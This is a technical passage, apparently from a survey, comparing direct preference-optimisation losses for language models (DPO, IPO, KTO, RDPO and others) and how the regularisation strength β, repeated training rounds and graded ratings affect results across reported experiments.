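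The ratio α/β acts as a temperature on whole responses, flattening their probabilities without changing their order. The usual sampling temperature flattens the distribution for each token, so unlikely tokens accumulate and long answers become incoherent. Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with β = 0.1 and used nine pairs of measures to assess the trade-off between quality and variety. On all nine pairs, their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised token temperature, and on six it beat every sampling method they tried.

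Quality still fell as variety grew, and the best α was between 0.1 and 1. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems. On the hardest grade-school problems, with 128 attempts each, using the separate coefficients did 10% better than DPO and 4% better than DPO with a raised temperature.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, ask which penalty would make the policy match the population's split exactly, so that π(y) is proportional to e^(r(y)). They look for a function R such that maximising E[r(y) + R(π(y))] has this solution:

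- At the maximum, r + R(π) + πR′(π) has the same value for every response.
- In the desired policy, r equals log π plus a constant.
- The derivative of πR(π) must therefore be −log π plus a constant.
- Integrating gives R(π) = −log π, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum.

The average of −log π is the entropy, so the answer is an entropy term with a coefficient of 1 and no reference.

This fails on real text because almost all of the 10^470 possible 100-token strings are gibberish. Even if each had a reward 20 lower than a sensible answer, it would be only about 500 million times less likely, and gibberish as a whole would take nearly all the probability. OPT-1.3B trained this way had a perplexity above 2,300, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. (Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step.)

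Xiao and colleagues therefore use the entropy term only where the reference probability is above a threshold, and the usual KL penalty elsewhere. With Llama-2-7B, β = 1 and a threshold of 0.3, the average divergence between the policy's and the reward model's odds on pairs of responses fell from 2.23 to 1.57. But matching preferences more closely did not make the answers more varied as measured by entropy, which fell from 1.05 to 0.79. The average answer also grew from 108 to 254 tokens. A whole response of ordinary length almost never has a probability as high as 0.3, so the program presumably applies the threshold to each token, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

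Whether a policy should match the split in raters' preferences depends on the question. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain that is choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish and needs to know whether its customers divide 90–10 or 20–80. They exclude questions with a single correct answer. Some disagreement also comes from raters' mistakes. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in their dialogue data, and that much of this was probably noise. If 20% of raters choose a wrong answer by accident, a policy that matches them repeats the error 20% of the time, while a smaller α largely removes it.

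These methods also match probabilities over strings rather than over opinions. If a model can phrase one view in a thousand ways and another in ten, and every phrasing has the same reward, an entropy-only policy expresses the first view 100 times as often as the second. MARA has the same limitation.

### Repeated rounds

Developers often train in several rounds. The policy from one round writes the responses that people compare in the next, and it may also replace the reference. Chen and colleagues analyse this process for IPO, assuming a tabular policy and unlimited labels. Let ρ be the current policy's weight in the new reference, and λ the share of compared responses that it supplies. One round is then

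new π(y) ∝ πref(y)^(1−ρ) × π(y)^ρ × e^(w(y)/β)

Here πref is the original reference and w(y) is the average win rate against the current mix of compared responses. (Chen and colleagues write α for ρ, and their β is the inverse of the one here.)

Suppose again that 80% of people prefer A to B and that the starting policy is uniform. Each round then adds IPO's margin of 0.3/β to the log-odds of A, whatever the mix of compared responses. The table gives the probability of A at β = 1.

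| Weight ρ of the current policy in the reference | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 1 |

Ten rounds with a fully refreshed reference have the same effect as one round at β = 0.1. When ρ is below 1, repeated rounds converge to the result of a single round at β(1 − ρ). Refreshing the reference can therefore weaken the regularisation a great deal even if β stays constant.

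Chen and colleagues prove a more general result for strongly transitive preferences in which each response does strictly better than the next against at least one opponent. If ρ = 1, the policy converges to always giving the top response, and a larger β only delays this. If ρ is below 1, the policy gets closer to this extreme as λ/(β(1 − ρ)) grows. They also argue that a more diverse reference cannot fundamentally prevent concentration because later rounds dilute the reference's influence. This is right for ρ = 1, but for smaller ρ the original reference's log-odds enter the limit in full, so the choice of reference still matters.

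Cyclic preferences cause a different problem. Suppose rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, each with probability ½ + c. If the policy drifts towards rock, more comparisons are against rock, so paper wins more often and the next policy drifts towards paper. When the original reference and the fixed source of responses are both uniform, the policy oscillates instead of settling at the uniform distribution if

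ρ² + c²λ²/(3β²) > 1

When the win rate is 80% (c = 0.3) and all responses come from the current policy (λ = 1), this happens for β below 0.17 if ρ = 0 and below 0.40 if ρ = 0.9. If ρ = 1, it happens at every β, as long as some of the responses come from the current policy.

Chen and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees convergence to a single policy from any starting point:

ρ + λ‖M‖/(2β) < 1

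M is the table of preference probabilities with ½ subtracted from each entry, and ‖M‖ is the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector. In the example, β has to exceed 0.26 for ρ = 0 and 2.6 for ρ = 0.9. The condition is stricter than necessary, so convergence should also occur for many smaller values of β. Using a fixed reference and including responses from other sources both make the condition easier to satisfy.

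To test these results, Chen and colleagues built preference tables from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored responses on several attributes. For each pair among four responses to a prompt, they picked an attribute at random and converted the difference in scores into a preference probability. They then applied the update 3,000 times to each table, without training a language model. Raising ρ or λ/β made the oscillations on cyclic tables larger on average and pushed the policy towards a single response on strongly transitive ones. Parallel experiments with DPO showed similar behaviour.

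Choosing a new attribute for each pair makes cycles more likely than applying one standard throughout. Even so, the final set contained only 118 cyclic tables and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. For most prompts, repeated training therefore seems more likely to lead to concentration than to oscillation.

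## What changes when feedback is graded instead of pairwise?

Suppose a rater scores responses from 1 to 5. A pair scored 5 and 4 gets the same comparison label as a pair scored 5 and 1, because the first response wins both times. DPO and IPO therefore treat the two pairs identically. A pair scored 2 and 1 also gets this label, so the label doesn't show how highly the responses were rated overall.

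Repeated comparisons of the same two responses can recover the size of the gap in quality between them. If one point on the scale equals one unit of Bradley-Terry reward, people choose the better response 73% of the time when the gap is one point and 98% of the time when it is four. But a typical dataset has only one label per pair, and large gaps are hard to measure even with many labels because the worse response so rarely wins. It wins about once in 3,000 comparisons when the gap is 8 points and about once in 22,000 when the gap is 10.

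A single pairwise comparison doesn't record how much better one response is, and that information matters when a model has to trade off one prompt against another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) considers two policies, one better on the first prompt and the other better on the second. Comparisons within each prompt look the same whether the first policy wins narrowly and loses badly or wins easily and loses narrowly, so no method can always choose the better policy from them. The proof assumes that comparisons reveal only the order of the responses. If people choose noisily, as in the Bradley-Terry model, how often they pick the worse response also carries information about how much better the other one is.

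### Regressing the margin on the rating gap

Let g be the preferred response's rating minus the rejected one's. The most direct way to use it is a squared loss:

(β × margin − ηg)²

Here η scales the ratings, and the target margin is ηg/β. Fisch and colleagues used the same loss with a reward model's outputs in place of ratings.

Take η = 1, β = 2 and a uniform reference. Scores of 5 and 4 give a target margin of 0.5, so the policy should choose the better response 62% of the time when it produces one of the two. Scores of 5 and 1 give a margin of 2, or 88%. Now double every score, so that the scale runs from 2 to 10. The second pair's gap becomes 8 and its loss becomes

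(2 × margin − 8)² = 4 × (margin − 4)²

The original scores with β = 1 give (margin − 4)², which has the same minimum. Doubling the rating scale therefore has the same effect as halving β. The factor of 4 changes only the speed of training.

Unlike IPO's targets, rating gaps add up. Responses rated 5, 4 and 1 have gaps of 1, 3 and 4, and because 1 + 3 = 4, a policy can meet all three targets at once. In a tabular setting, the optimal policy is the RLHF solution with the ratings as rewards. This holds for any set of pairs in the dataset, as long as a chain of pairs connects all the responses. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the three responses have probabilities of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01.

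Using score gaps as training targets depends on consistent raters. If one person scores both responses, subtraction removes that person's general harshness or generosity. If different people score them, the gap can have the wrong sign, as when a harsh rater gives the better response 3 and a generous one gives the worse response 4. Subtraction also doesn't remove differences in how widely raters spread their scores. If one rater scores a pair 5 and 4 and another scores it 5 and 1, the squared loss is minimised at the average gap of 2.5, most of which comes from the second rater. Training on a rater whose gaps are four times as wide has the same effect as dividing β by four.

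Raters may use the same scale differently. A developer can correct for this by subtracting each rater's mean score and dividing by the spread of that rater's scores, but this erases real differences in answer quality if some raters happened to see better answers. Comparisons within a pair avoid both problems.

### Squared and logistic distances

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, place many losses in one framework. Training should make a = β × margin match b = ηg, and methods differ in how they measure the distance between the two:

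- The squared distance is ½(a − b)².
- The logistic distance is the KL divergence between two coin flips, KL(σ(b) ‖ σ(a)), where each number is the probability of heads.

Apart from a constant, the logistic distance is the DPO loss with a soft label, which counts the preferred response as the winner with probability σ(b) rather than 1. An infinite b gives DPO, and a constant finite b gives DPO with label smoothing. The squared distance with b = ½ gives IPO. In this framework, DPO and IPO each assume that the gap in quality is the same for every pair.

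Both distances are zero when a = b, but the squared distance pulls a towards b with strength b − a, and the logistic one with strength σ(b) − σ(a). At the start of training, when a = 0, gaps of 1 and 4 give pulls of 1 and 4 under the squared distance, but only 0.23 and 0.48 under the logistic one. So a few very large gaps, which may be rating errors, can dominate the squared version.

The framework also applies to reinforcement learning. If the policy generates new responses during training, a version of the squared distance for several responses has the same gradient as REINFORCE leave-one-out, a standard algorithm that scores each response against the average of the others.

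### Rating-dependent offsets

Another option keeps DPO's logistic loss and shifts it by an amount that depends on the ratings. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, use

−log σ(β × margin − Δ), with Δ = α log g

Like SimPO's fixed offset, this creates no finite target. Repeating the earlier calculation for a single label, where t is the step size times the number of steps, gives a late margin of about

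(log(2β²t) + Δ)/β

The offset therefore adds Δ/β to the margin, so strong preferences end up further apart than weak ones.

The logarithm makes the offset negative when the reward gap g is below 1. In an experiment on film reviews, negative reviews had rewards between 0 and 0.5, and positive ones had rewards between 1.5 and 2. Pairs with opposite sentiments therefore had offsets between 0 and 0.69, while pairs with the same sentiment had offsets below −0.69 and so had less influence on training. The model reached a positive-sentiment score of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4 with the logarithm, but needed a divergence of about 1 when the offset was the raw gap.

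Amini and colleagues also used people's ratings of summaries on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 chose the offset model's output over DPO's in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons at five sampling temperatures. With 100 prompts at each temperature, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so only the 62% is clearly above chance.

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, derive a similar loss from the RLHF objective. Their method, RDPO, adds the ratings to the reward r that explains the comparisons:

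maximise over π: E[r(y) + (β/β₁) × rating(y)] − β KL(π ‖ πref)

The optimum is proportional to πref(y) e^(r(y)/β + rating(y)/β₁), so β₁ acts as a separate regularisation coefficient for the ratings, and a smaller β₁ means more trust in them. Solving for r and substituting it into the Bradley-Terry loss, as in DPO, gives

−log σ(β × margin − (β/β₁)g)

If the ratings equal the true rewards, the same evidence enters the optimum twice, and the result is the RLHF solution with a regularisation coefficient of ββ₁/(β + β₁). The main experiments used β = β₁ = 0.1, which gives 0.05, while the DPO baseline used 0.1. RDPO therefore had weaker regularisation than DPO as well as more information.

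### When the ratings are inaccurate

RDPO's guarantee compares two errors. Let E_rating be the mean squared error of the rating gaps, and E_DPO the bound on DPO's squared error from comparisons alone, which grows like e^(4R)/n for rewards up to R and n comparisons. If β₁ = β × E_rating/E_DPO, then RDPO falls short of the optimal policy by at most a constant times

√(C × min(E_DPO, E_rating))

where C is the coverage coefficient of the worst-covered policy. Accurate ratings improve the bound, and poor ones leave it at DPO's level. But this choice of β₁ requires knowing how inaccurate the ratings are, and β₁ also changes the regularised objective that measures the shortfall.

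As in χPO, adding a χ² penalty makes the bound depend only on the optimal policy's coverage, if the reference policy generated the data. Viano and colleagues found that the χ² term could make training numerically unstable.

Their second method, ML-RDPO, adds a regression term to the DPO loss:

−log σ(β × margin) + (β × margin − g)²/(2V)

V is the assumed variance of the noise in the rating gaps. The second term drops out for pairs without ratings, and ML-RDPO still beat DPO when only half of the pairs had ratings. ML-RDPO's error bound avoids the exponential dependence on R because ratings can distinguish a gap of 8 from a gap of 10 without relying on the rare comparisons in which the worse response wins.

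The main experiments used V = 0.01. At that value the DPO term moves the target for β × margin by at most 0.005, so the method is almost pure regression. It still did better than a pure regression baseline, but that baseline used a tenth of the learning rate, so the difference probably comes from optimisation rather than from the comparison labels.

The experiments trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, which has ratings from GPT-4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their answers with GPT-4's on two benchmarks. RDPO came first in three of the six tests and second or third in the others, but the result depended on β₁. Zephyr-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval was 15.1% before training. After training, it was 11.7% at β₁ = 1, 23.4% at 0.1 and 16.0% at 0.01. At β₁ = 1 the offset is a tenth of the rating gap, so the loss is close to plain DPO. The drop below the starting model's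 score at this setting suggests that the DPO settings were poor in this set-up, which would make any alternative look better.

Viano and colleagues also swapped the two ratings in up to 30% of pairs without changing the labels. RDPO's performance barely dropped at β₁ = 0.1 but fell quickly at 0.025. At β₁ = β, a swap turns an offset of 4 into −4 and cuts the pair's initial weight from 0.98 to 0.02, so the pair has little effect on training instead of teaching the reverse preference. This explains why RDPO tolerated the swaps at 0.1, but not why it deteriorated at 0.025.

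### Scoring one response at a time

Methods that use only the gap between two ratings can't distinguish a pair of good responses from a pair of bad ones. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) labels each response separately as acceptable or unacceptable. A developer who has ratings can convert them to labels by choosing a threshold, such as accepting scores of 4 and above. Responses scored 5 and 1 then get opposite labels, and responses scored 5 and 4 get the same one.

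With s(y) = log(π(y)/πref(y)) as before, the loss is

- λ₁ × [1 − σ(β(s(y) − z₀))] for an acceptable response
- λ₂ × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − s(y)))] for an unacceptable one

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1 by default. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. The design comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point and become less sensitive to further changes the farther they are from it.

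The reference point deals with the unknown log Z, which DPO removes by subtracting one response from another. At the RLHF optimum, s(y) = r(y)/β − log Z. The KL divergence is the average of s over the policy's own responses, so

β(s(y) − z₀) = r(y) − E[r(y′)], with y′ drawn from π

KTO compares a response's log-ratio with z₀, the average log-ratio of the policy's responses, whereas DPO compares it with the log-ratio of the rejected response. In practice, KTO only approximates z₀. It pairs prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch, averages the log-ratios and replaces a negative result with zero.

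Let x = β(s(y) − z₀) for an acceptable response. The response's weight is β times the slope of the logistic function, σ(x)σ(−x). The table compares this weight with those from the other losses, for which x is β × margin.

| Loss | x = −10 | x = −5 | x = 0 | x = 5 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 0.00005 | 0.0066 | 0.25 | 0.0066 | 0.00005 |
| DPO | 0.99995 | 0.993 | 0.5 | 0.0067 | 0.00005 |
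| Regression, target 1 | 11 | 6 | 1 | −4 | −9 |

If a rater mistakenly accepts a bad answer that the policy has learned to avoid, at x = −5, KTO barely updates on the label, while DPO would make a nearly maximal update on a pair at the same point. But KTO also barely updates on a good answer that the policy wrongly avoids. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this can cause underfitting, and suggest a smaller β and more passes through the data.

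The protection is also absent at the start of training, when every response has x = 0 and the weight is largest. A mislabelled response's score becomes extreme only if training on other examples moves it. In a tabular setting, other examples don't affect its score, so KTO would learn the wrong label.

Saturation has another effect when raters disagree. If a share q of them accept a response, its average loss is

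q + (1 − 2q)σ(x)

With z₀ held fixed, this loss keeps falling as x grows whenever q is above one half. A 51% majority therefore pushes x in the same direction as a 99% majority, only more slowly, and β does not give x a finite optimum in either case. Ethayarajh and colleagues present KTO's tendency to follow the majority as an advantage over DPO, whose optimum can still favour the minority's response when the reference model does. But they compare DPO's optimum with a single KTO step, and a single DPO step from the reference model also makes the majority's response relatively more likely.

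Their ablations give better evidence for saturation. They trained a Zephyr model for one pass over UltraFeedback and tested it on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and hard reasoning tasks (BBH).

| Method | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| KTO | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| KTO without z₀ | 49.5% | 49.0% |
| KTO with log σ(x) in place of σ(x) | 42.5% | 43.2% |
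| KTO with x in place of σ(x) | 42.0% | 6.1% |

The log σ(x) version keeps pushing on examples that the policy fits badly, as DPO does, and it loses most of KTO's advantage.

### A test with a known judge

Sun and colleagues compared several of these losses in a synthetic experiment that used a large reward model in place of a human judge. Llama 3 models wrote several responses to each of 120,000 prompts. The response that the reward model scored highest became the preferred one, and a random response the rejected one. The same reward model then evaluated the trained models, so the experiment measures how well each method optimises a known standard. The table shows win rates against the starting model on 1,024 test prompts.

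| Method | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| SimPO | 71.6% | 79.6% |
| Logistic distance | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| Squared distance | 63.3% | 72.1% |
| KTO | 65.8% | 68.9% |
| Logistic distance, new responses during training | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Squared distance, new responses during training | 77.9% | 78.5% |

DPO used only the order of the responses, yet it did about as well as the logistic distance and better than the squared distance, both of which used the judge's exact scores. One likely reason is that the best of several responses is usually clearly better than a random one, so the size of the gap added little. Using four responses per prompt instead of two made no consistent difference.

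KTO did worse than DPO, SimPO and the logistic distance at both model sizes, though it beat the squared distance on the 8B model. Ethayarajh and colleagues predict that DPO will do better than KTO when labels contain little noise, as these did. But the 8B run used a tenth of the learning rate they recommend for KTO at that size, and a randomly chosen response isn't necessarily unacceptable.

The exact scores were more useful for judging new responses. Three rounds of this training, each starting from the previous policy and using it as the new reference, raised the 70B model's win rate to 90.1%. Sun and colleagues argue that this differs from lowering β because each new reference is better. However, as with repeated rounds of IPO, three rounds at β have the same exact optimum as one round at β/3, so any difference must come from the training process.

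When they replaced the judge with a reward model learned from the preference data, the gains nearly disappeared. Win rates with the logistic distance fell to 57.3% for the 8B model and 52.9% for the 70B model. The judge's scores dropped while the learned reward kept rising.

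## How much do the loss and β matter in language models?

Many of the experiments described so far compared a new loss with DPO at a single β, so any difference in results could have come from the loss or from the strength of regularisation. To separate the two, researchers have to train with each loss at many values of β and compare the best result from each.

### Eight losses after tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, did this for eight losses. Four are pairwise, meaning they depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. The other four, called pointwise in the paper, separately raise the preferred response's score and lower the rejected one's.

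In the table, a is the preferred response's score and b is the rejected response's score. For most methods, the score is log(π(y)/πref(y)). SimPO uses the average log-probability per token. ORPO and ASFT use the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the geometric mean probability per token, and need no reference policy. The last three columns give results for Llama 3.1 8B: the best β, the AlpacaEval 2 score corrected for answer length, and the score on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user prompts.

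| Method | Loss | Best β | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(β(a − b)) | 0.003 | 26.8% | 19.0% |
| IPO | (a − b − 1/(2β))² | 0.001 | 28.2% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | −log σ(β(a − b) − γ) | 1.0 | 27.7% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | −log σ(β(a − b)) | 0.5 | 28.3% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | σ(βb) − σ(βa) | 0.003 | 23.2% | 17.3% |
| NCA | −log σ(βa) − ½ log σ(−βa) − ½ log σ(−βb) | 0.0003 | 23.2% | 15.1% |
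| Cal-DPO | −log σ(a − b) + (a − 1/(2β))² + (b + 1/(2β))² | 0.0003 | 23.2% | 15.2% |
| ASFT | −log σ(βa) − log σ(−βb) | 0.1 | 20.8% | 13.5% |

All eight methods started from the same supervised model and trained on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The plan was to test each method with at least six values of β and four learning rates, but at this size DPO and IPO were tested with three learning rates and SimPO with only one.

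ORPO and ASFT needed changes to fit this plan because their original versions add the preference loss to supervised fine-tuning in a single stage and have no β. In a preliminary experiment, moving the supervised part into its own stage raised ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score from 14.8% to 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%. On Reddit summaries, tuning β instead of leaving it at 1 added 7 percentage points to ORPO's win rate and 43 to ASFT's, so most of ASFT's apparent weakness on that task came from the missing β.

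After tuning, the four pairwise losses are hard to tell apart. Their ArenaHard scores span only 2.5 points, and each score is uncertain by about 2 points in either direction. The pointwise losses do worse, but even the weakest improves greatly on the supervised model, which scored 2.6%. The same split between pairwise and pointwise losses appeared with Mistral 7B.

On other tasks the split was smaller or absent:

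- With Llama 3.2 3B on the same data, all eight methods scored between 10.3% and 11.4% on AlpacaEval 2.
- On Reddit summaries, seven methods won 90–93% of comparisons and ASFT won 87%. The highest score went to APO-Zero, a pointwise method.
- On mathematics problems, which need no judge, Qwen2.5-14B averaged 31.5–32.8% with the pairwise losses and 30.8–31.0% with the pointwise ones, up from 24.0% before preference training. With the 7B model the two ranges overlapped.

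Picking the best of many runs by test performance favours methods with more runs. At 8B this bias worked against the pairwise losses, which had about 70 combinations of β and learning rate in total, against about 110 for the pointwise losses. ORPO and ASFT use the same score, so the gap between their results must come from how the loss uses it. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried two further scores in both pairwise and pointwise form on the mathematics task, and the pairwise form did better each time, though at 7B only by 0.2–0.3 points.

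The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain because many methods did best at the edge of the range of learning rates tried. At 8B, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO did best at the lowest rate, and DPO and IPO did best at the highest, so a wider range might have helped either group. On Mistral, most methods of both kinds did best at the lowest rate.

### Why pointwise losses might fall behind

Adding the same amount to both responses' scores changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one. Suppose that, under ASFT with β = 1, the preferred response to a prompt has a score of 2 and the rejected one has a score of 1. The loss pushes the preferred score up with strength 0.12 and the rejected score down with strength 0.73, so the net push on the two scores is downward. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that a model has limited capacity, and that pointwise losses use some of it to move each prompt's overall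 score level instead of ranking difficult pairs.

They tested this with a small neural network. Each of 2,000 artificial prompts was a number between 0 and 1 and had two responses, each with a numerical quality. The network took a prompt and one response's quality as input and output a score. In one condition, they added 0.9 to the quality of both responses whenever the prompt was below 0.5, which raised the level for those prompts without changing how their two responses ranked. Without the added level, all the losses ranked equally well. With it, the pairwise losses ranked better when the network had three hidden units, but not when it had one unit or more than four. In the networks trained with pointwise losses, differences between prompts accounted for less of the variation in scores, as expected from the argument.

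They interpret these results as reflecting three levels of difficulty. If a task is too hard for the model, neither kind of loss can do well, and if it is easy, the model has capacity to spare, so the wasted capacity matters only at intermediate difficulty. But a network with one hidden unit can already rank every pair correctly by outputting an increasing function of the quality it is shown, so the similar results at one unit can't mean that the task was too hard for it. For the language models, the levels of difficulty are assigned after the fact. The mathematics tasks would have to count as too hard for the 7B model, even though training raised the average from 22% to about 30%.

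The argument also fits some losses better than others. ASFT's scores come from the model's own probabilities, so their level differs between prompts from the start. APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO use log-ratios to the reference, which are all zero at the start, so there is no level to remove. These three losses instead resist later drift, including the fall in both responses' probabilities seen in likelihood displacement. If resisting drift is what lowers their performance, then stopping the drift helped less on these benchmarks than ranking the pairs better.

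### How far β can fall

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) varied β for two models trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. The table gives the models' length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores and shows how often each model gave the preferred response in a held-out pair the higher probability.

| β | Mistral 7B: score | Preferred more likely | Tulu 2 7B: score | Preferred more likely |
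|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6% | 43.5% | 8.5% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 49.5% | 9.4% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.3% | 51.3% | 10.0% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 54.4% | 10.5% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 60.5% | 7.9% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

Weakening the regularisation by lowering β improved the answers until β reached 0.01 or 0.02, and then made them worse. Tang and colleagues found the same rise and fall on summaries, and this pattern is a sign of overoptimisation in a method without a reward model. The policy's agreement with the held-out labels kept rising as β fell, even when its answers were getting worse. A developer who chose β by that agreement would have picked the worst DPO setting in the table for both models.

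Liu and colleagues also found that as β fell, more tokens had probabilities far from the reference model's, which may be how the model becomes unstable. Tuning β also changed the ranking of methods. At its best β, DPO beat ORPO, which earlier comparisons had favoured.

Performance fell more steeply in a 2026 sweep by Dutulescu and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and factual questions. DPO did best at β of about 0.02, declined sharply below that, and lost nearly all its performance at 0.002. Their own method, which reduces the push against some tokens of the rejected response, kept improving as β fell and reached 47.8 at β = 0.002.

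That gain is much larger than the differences between methods at their default settings. In the main comparison, which used β = 0.1 for DPO, IPO and the new method, eight methods averaged between 40.3 and 42.0, and the supervised model scored 39.9. The new method led DPO by 0.97 points there, but the two were trained with different learning rates, 10⁻⁵ for the new method and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for DPO. In the sweep, both used 10⁻⁵ and behaved similarly when β was large.

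Dutulescu and colleagues ran a control that helps explain the new method's stability. The control gave every rejected token the same weight, 0.489, the average under their method. At β = 0.002 it scored 45.7, so most of the improvement over the supervised model doesn't depend on choosing the right tokens. Choosing them added 2.1 points, more than half of which came from a single coding benchmark, HumanEval+.

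Giving only the rejected response a weight below 1 weakens the push against it and also makes the loss sensitive to the overall level of the log-probabilities. If the log-probabilities of both responses fall by 10, DPO's margin is unchanged. With a weight of 0.489 on the rejected response, the weighted margin falls by 5.1 and the loss rises. The same sensitivity may hurt the performance of the pointwise losses in Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments. It seems to be unhelpful when β is well tuned and protective when β is very small.

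### A separate β for each pair

A single β applies the same regularisation strength to every pair. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes ε-DPO, which adjusts β for each pair during training. The method checks whether the policy would separate the two responses better with a slightly smaller β, β/(1 + ε), or a slightly larger one, β/(1 − ε).

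Training extra models to find out would be too expensive, so the method estimates them. For each next token, a language model produces a list of scores called logits. By the formula for the optimal policy, a smaller β moves the policy further from the reference in the same direction, so ε-DPO uses

(1 + ε) × (policy's logits) − ε × (reference's logits)

For a larger β, the method swaps the signs of ε and moves back towards the reference. DPO already runs both models on every pair, so this takes no extra passes. The method then compares the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one under the three policies. The pair gets the smaller β if the log-odds rise steadily as β falls, the larger β if they fall steadily, and keeps its current β otherwise.

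For small ε, a pair gets a smaller β if its margin is larger than the preferred response's total KL divergence minus the rejected one's. Each total is the sum, along the response, of the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference's next-token predictions. When the two totals are similar, this means that the margin is positive. Pairs that training has already begun to separate may then move further from the reference, while pairs that have moved in the wrong direction get a target closer to it.

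After each step, the average β across the batch becomes the starting value for the next, so the method also changes the overall strength of regularisation. If ε = 0.01, and at each step three quarters of the pairs get the smaller β and the rest get the larger, β would fall about tenfold over the roughly 480 steps of one pass through UltraFeedback in batches of 128.

Lee and colleagues report that ε-DPO beats most direct methods on three chat benchmarks. It also beats two simpler ways of relaxing the penalty, one that adjusts β for a whole batch and one that periodically replaces the reference with the current policy. Crediting the gain to per-pair control would also require comparing ε-DPO with DPO at the same average β, or with a β that falls on a schedule.

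### What changes inside the models

Two models with similar benchmark scores could still differ internally. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Four of the methods were DPO, SimPO, ORPO and KTO. The other two were reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. PPO is the standard choice for RLHF, and GRPO scores each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt.

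Their main measure was the accuracy of a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict which of two responses the judge preferred. They trained a probe at every layer, and the table gives the accuracy of the best one.

| Model | Before | DPO | ORPO | PPO | SimPO | GRPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.4% | 80.3% | 78.6% | 84.7% | 84.6% | 94.6% | 95.8% |
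| Qwen3-4B | 89.0% | 84.7% | 85.4% | 89.0% | 89.1% | 94.8% | 97.0% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 76.6% | 76.7% | 76.9% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 81.8% | 92.2% |

KTO and GRPO made preferences easier to read from the activations in all three models, while PPO and SimPO made almost no difference. DPO and ORPO made preferences harder to read in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM.

Sinha and colleagues used crosscoders to see how the activations had changed. A crosscoder describes the activations of the original and trained models with one shared set of features, so researchers can see whether each feature has kept its direction and strength. Many shared features pointed in a different direction after DPO, and many had become weaker after ORPO. This evidence is less reliable than the probe results, because about 95% of the crosscoders' features never became active.

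The probe accuracies don't track the quality of the answers. KTO raised accuracy on Llama by 11 percentage points, but the model's MT-Bench score went from 6.33 to 6.31. DPO lowered accuracy, but the score rose to 6.45. ORPO's score fell to 2.12, but its learning rate here was ten times DPO's, and it was among the best methods in Gorbatovski and colleagues' tuned comparison. The drop is therefore probably due more to the settings than to the loss.

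The same problem affects the whole comparison, since each method had only one setting. GRPO ran with no KL penalty, PPO with a coefficient of 0.05 and KTO with β = 0.1, and the paper doesn't state DPO's β. The probes also appear to have used the version of UltraFeedback that matched each training method. KTO's version lists responses singly, so some of the differences may come from the test pairs. These training runs changed the models in different ways, but the results can't separate the effects of the loss, the regularisation and the data.

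### Why a β from one setup may not suit another

The best β in Gorbatovski and colleagues' sweeps varied widely even for a single loss.

| Model and task | DPO: β | DPO: learning rate | IPO: β | SimPO: β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | 0.05 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, chat | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 0.003 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 0.005 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.001 | 2 |
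| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.05 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics | 0.05 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.005 | 20 |

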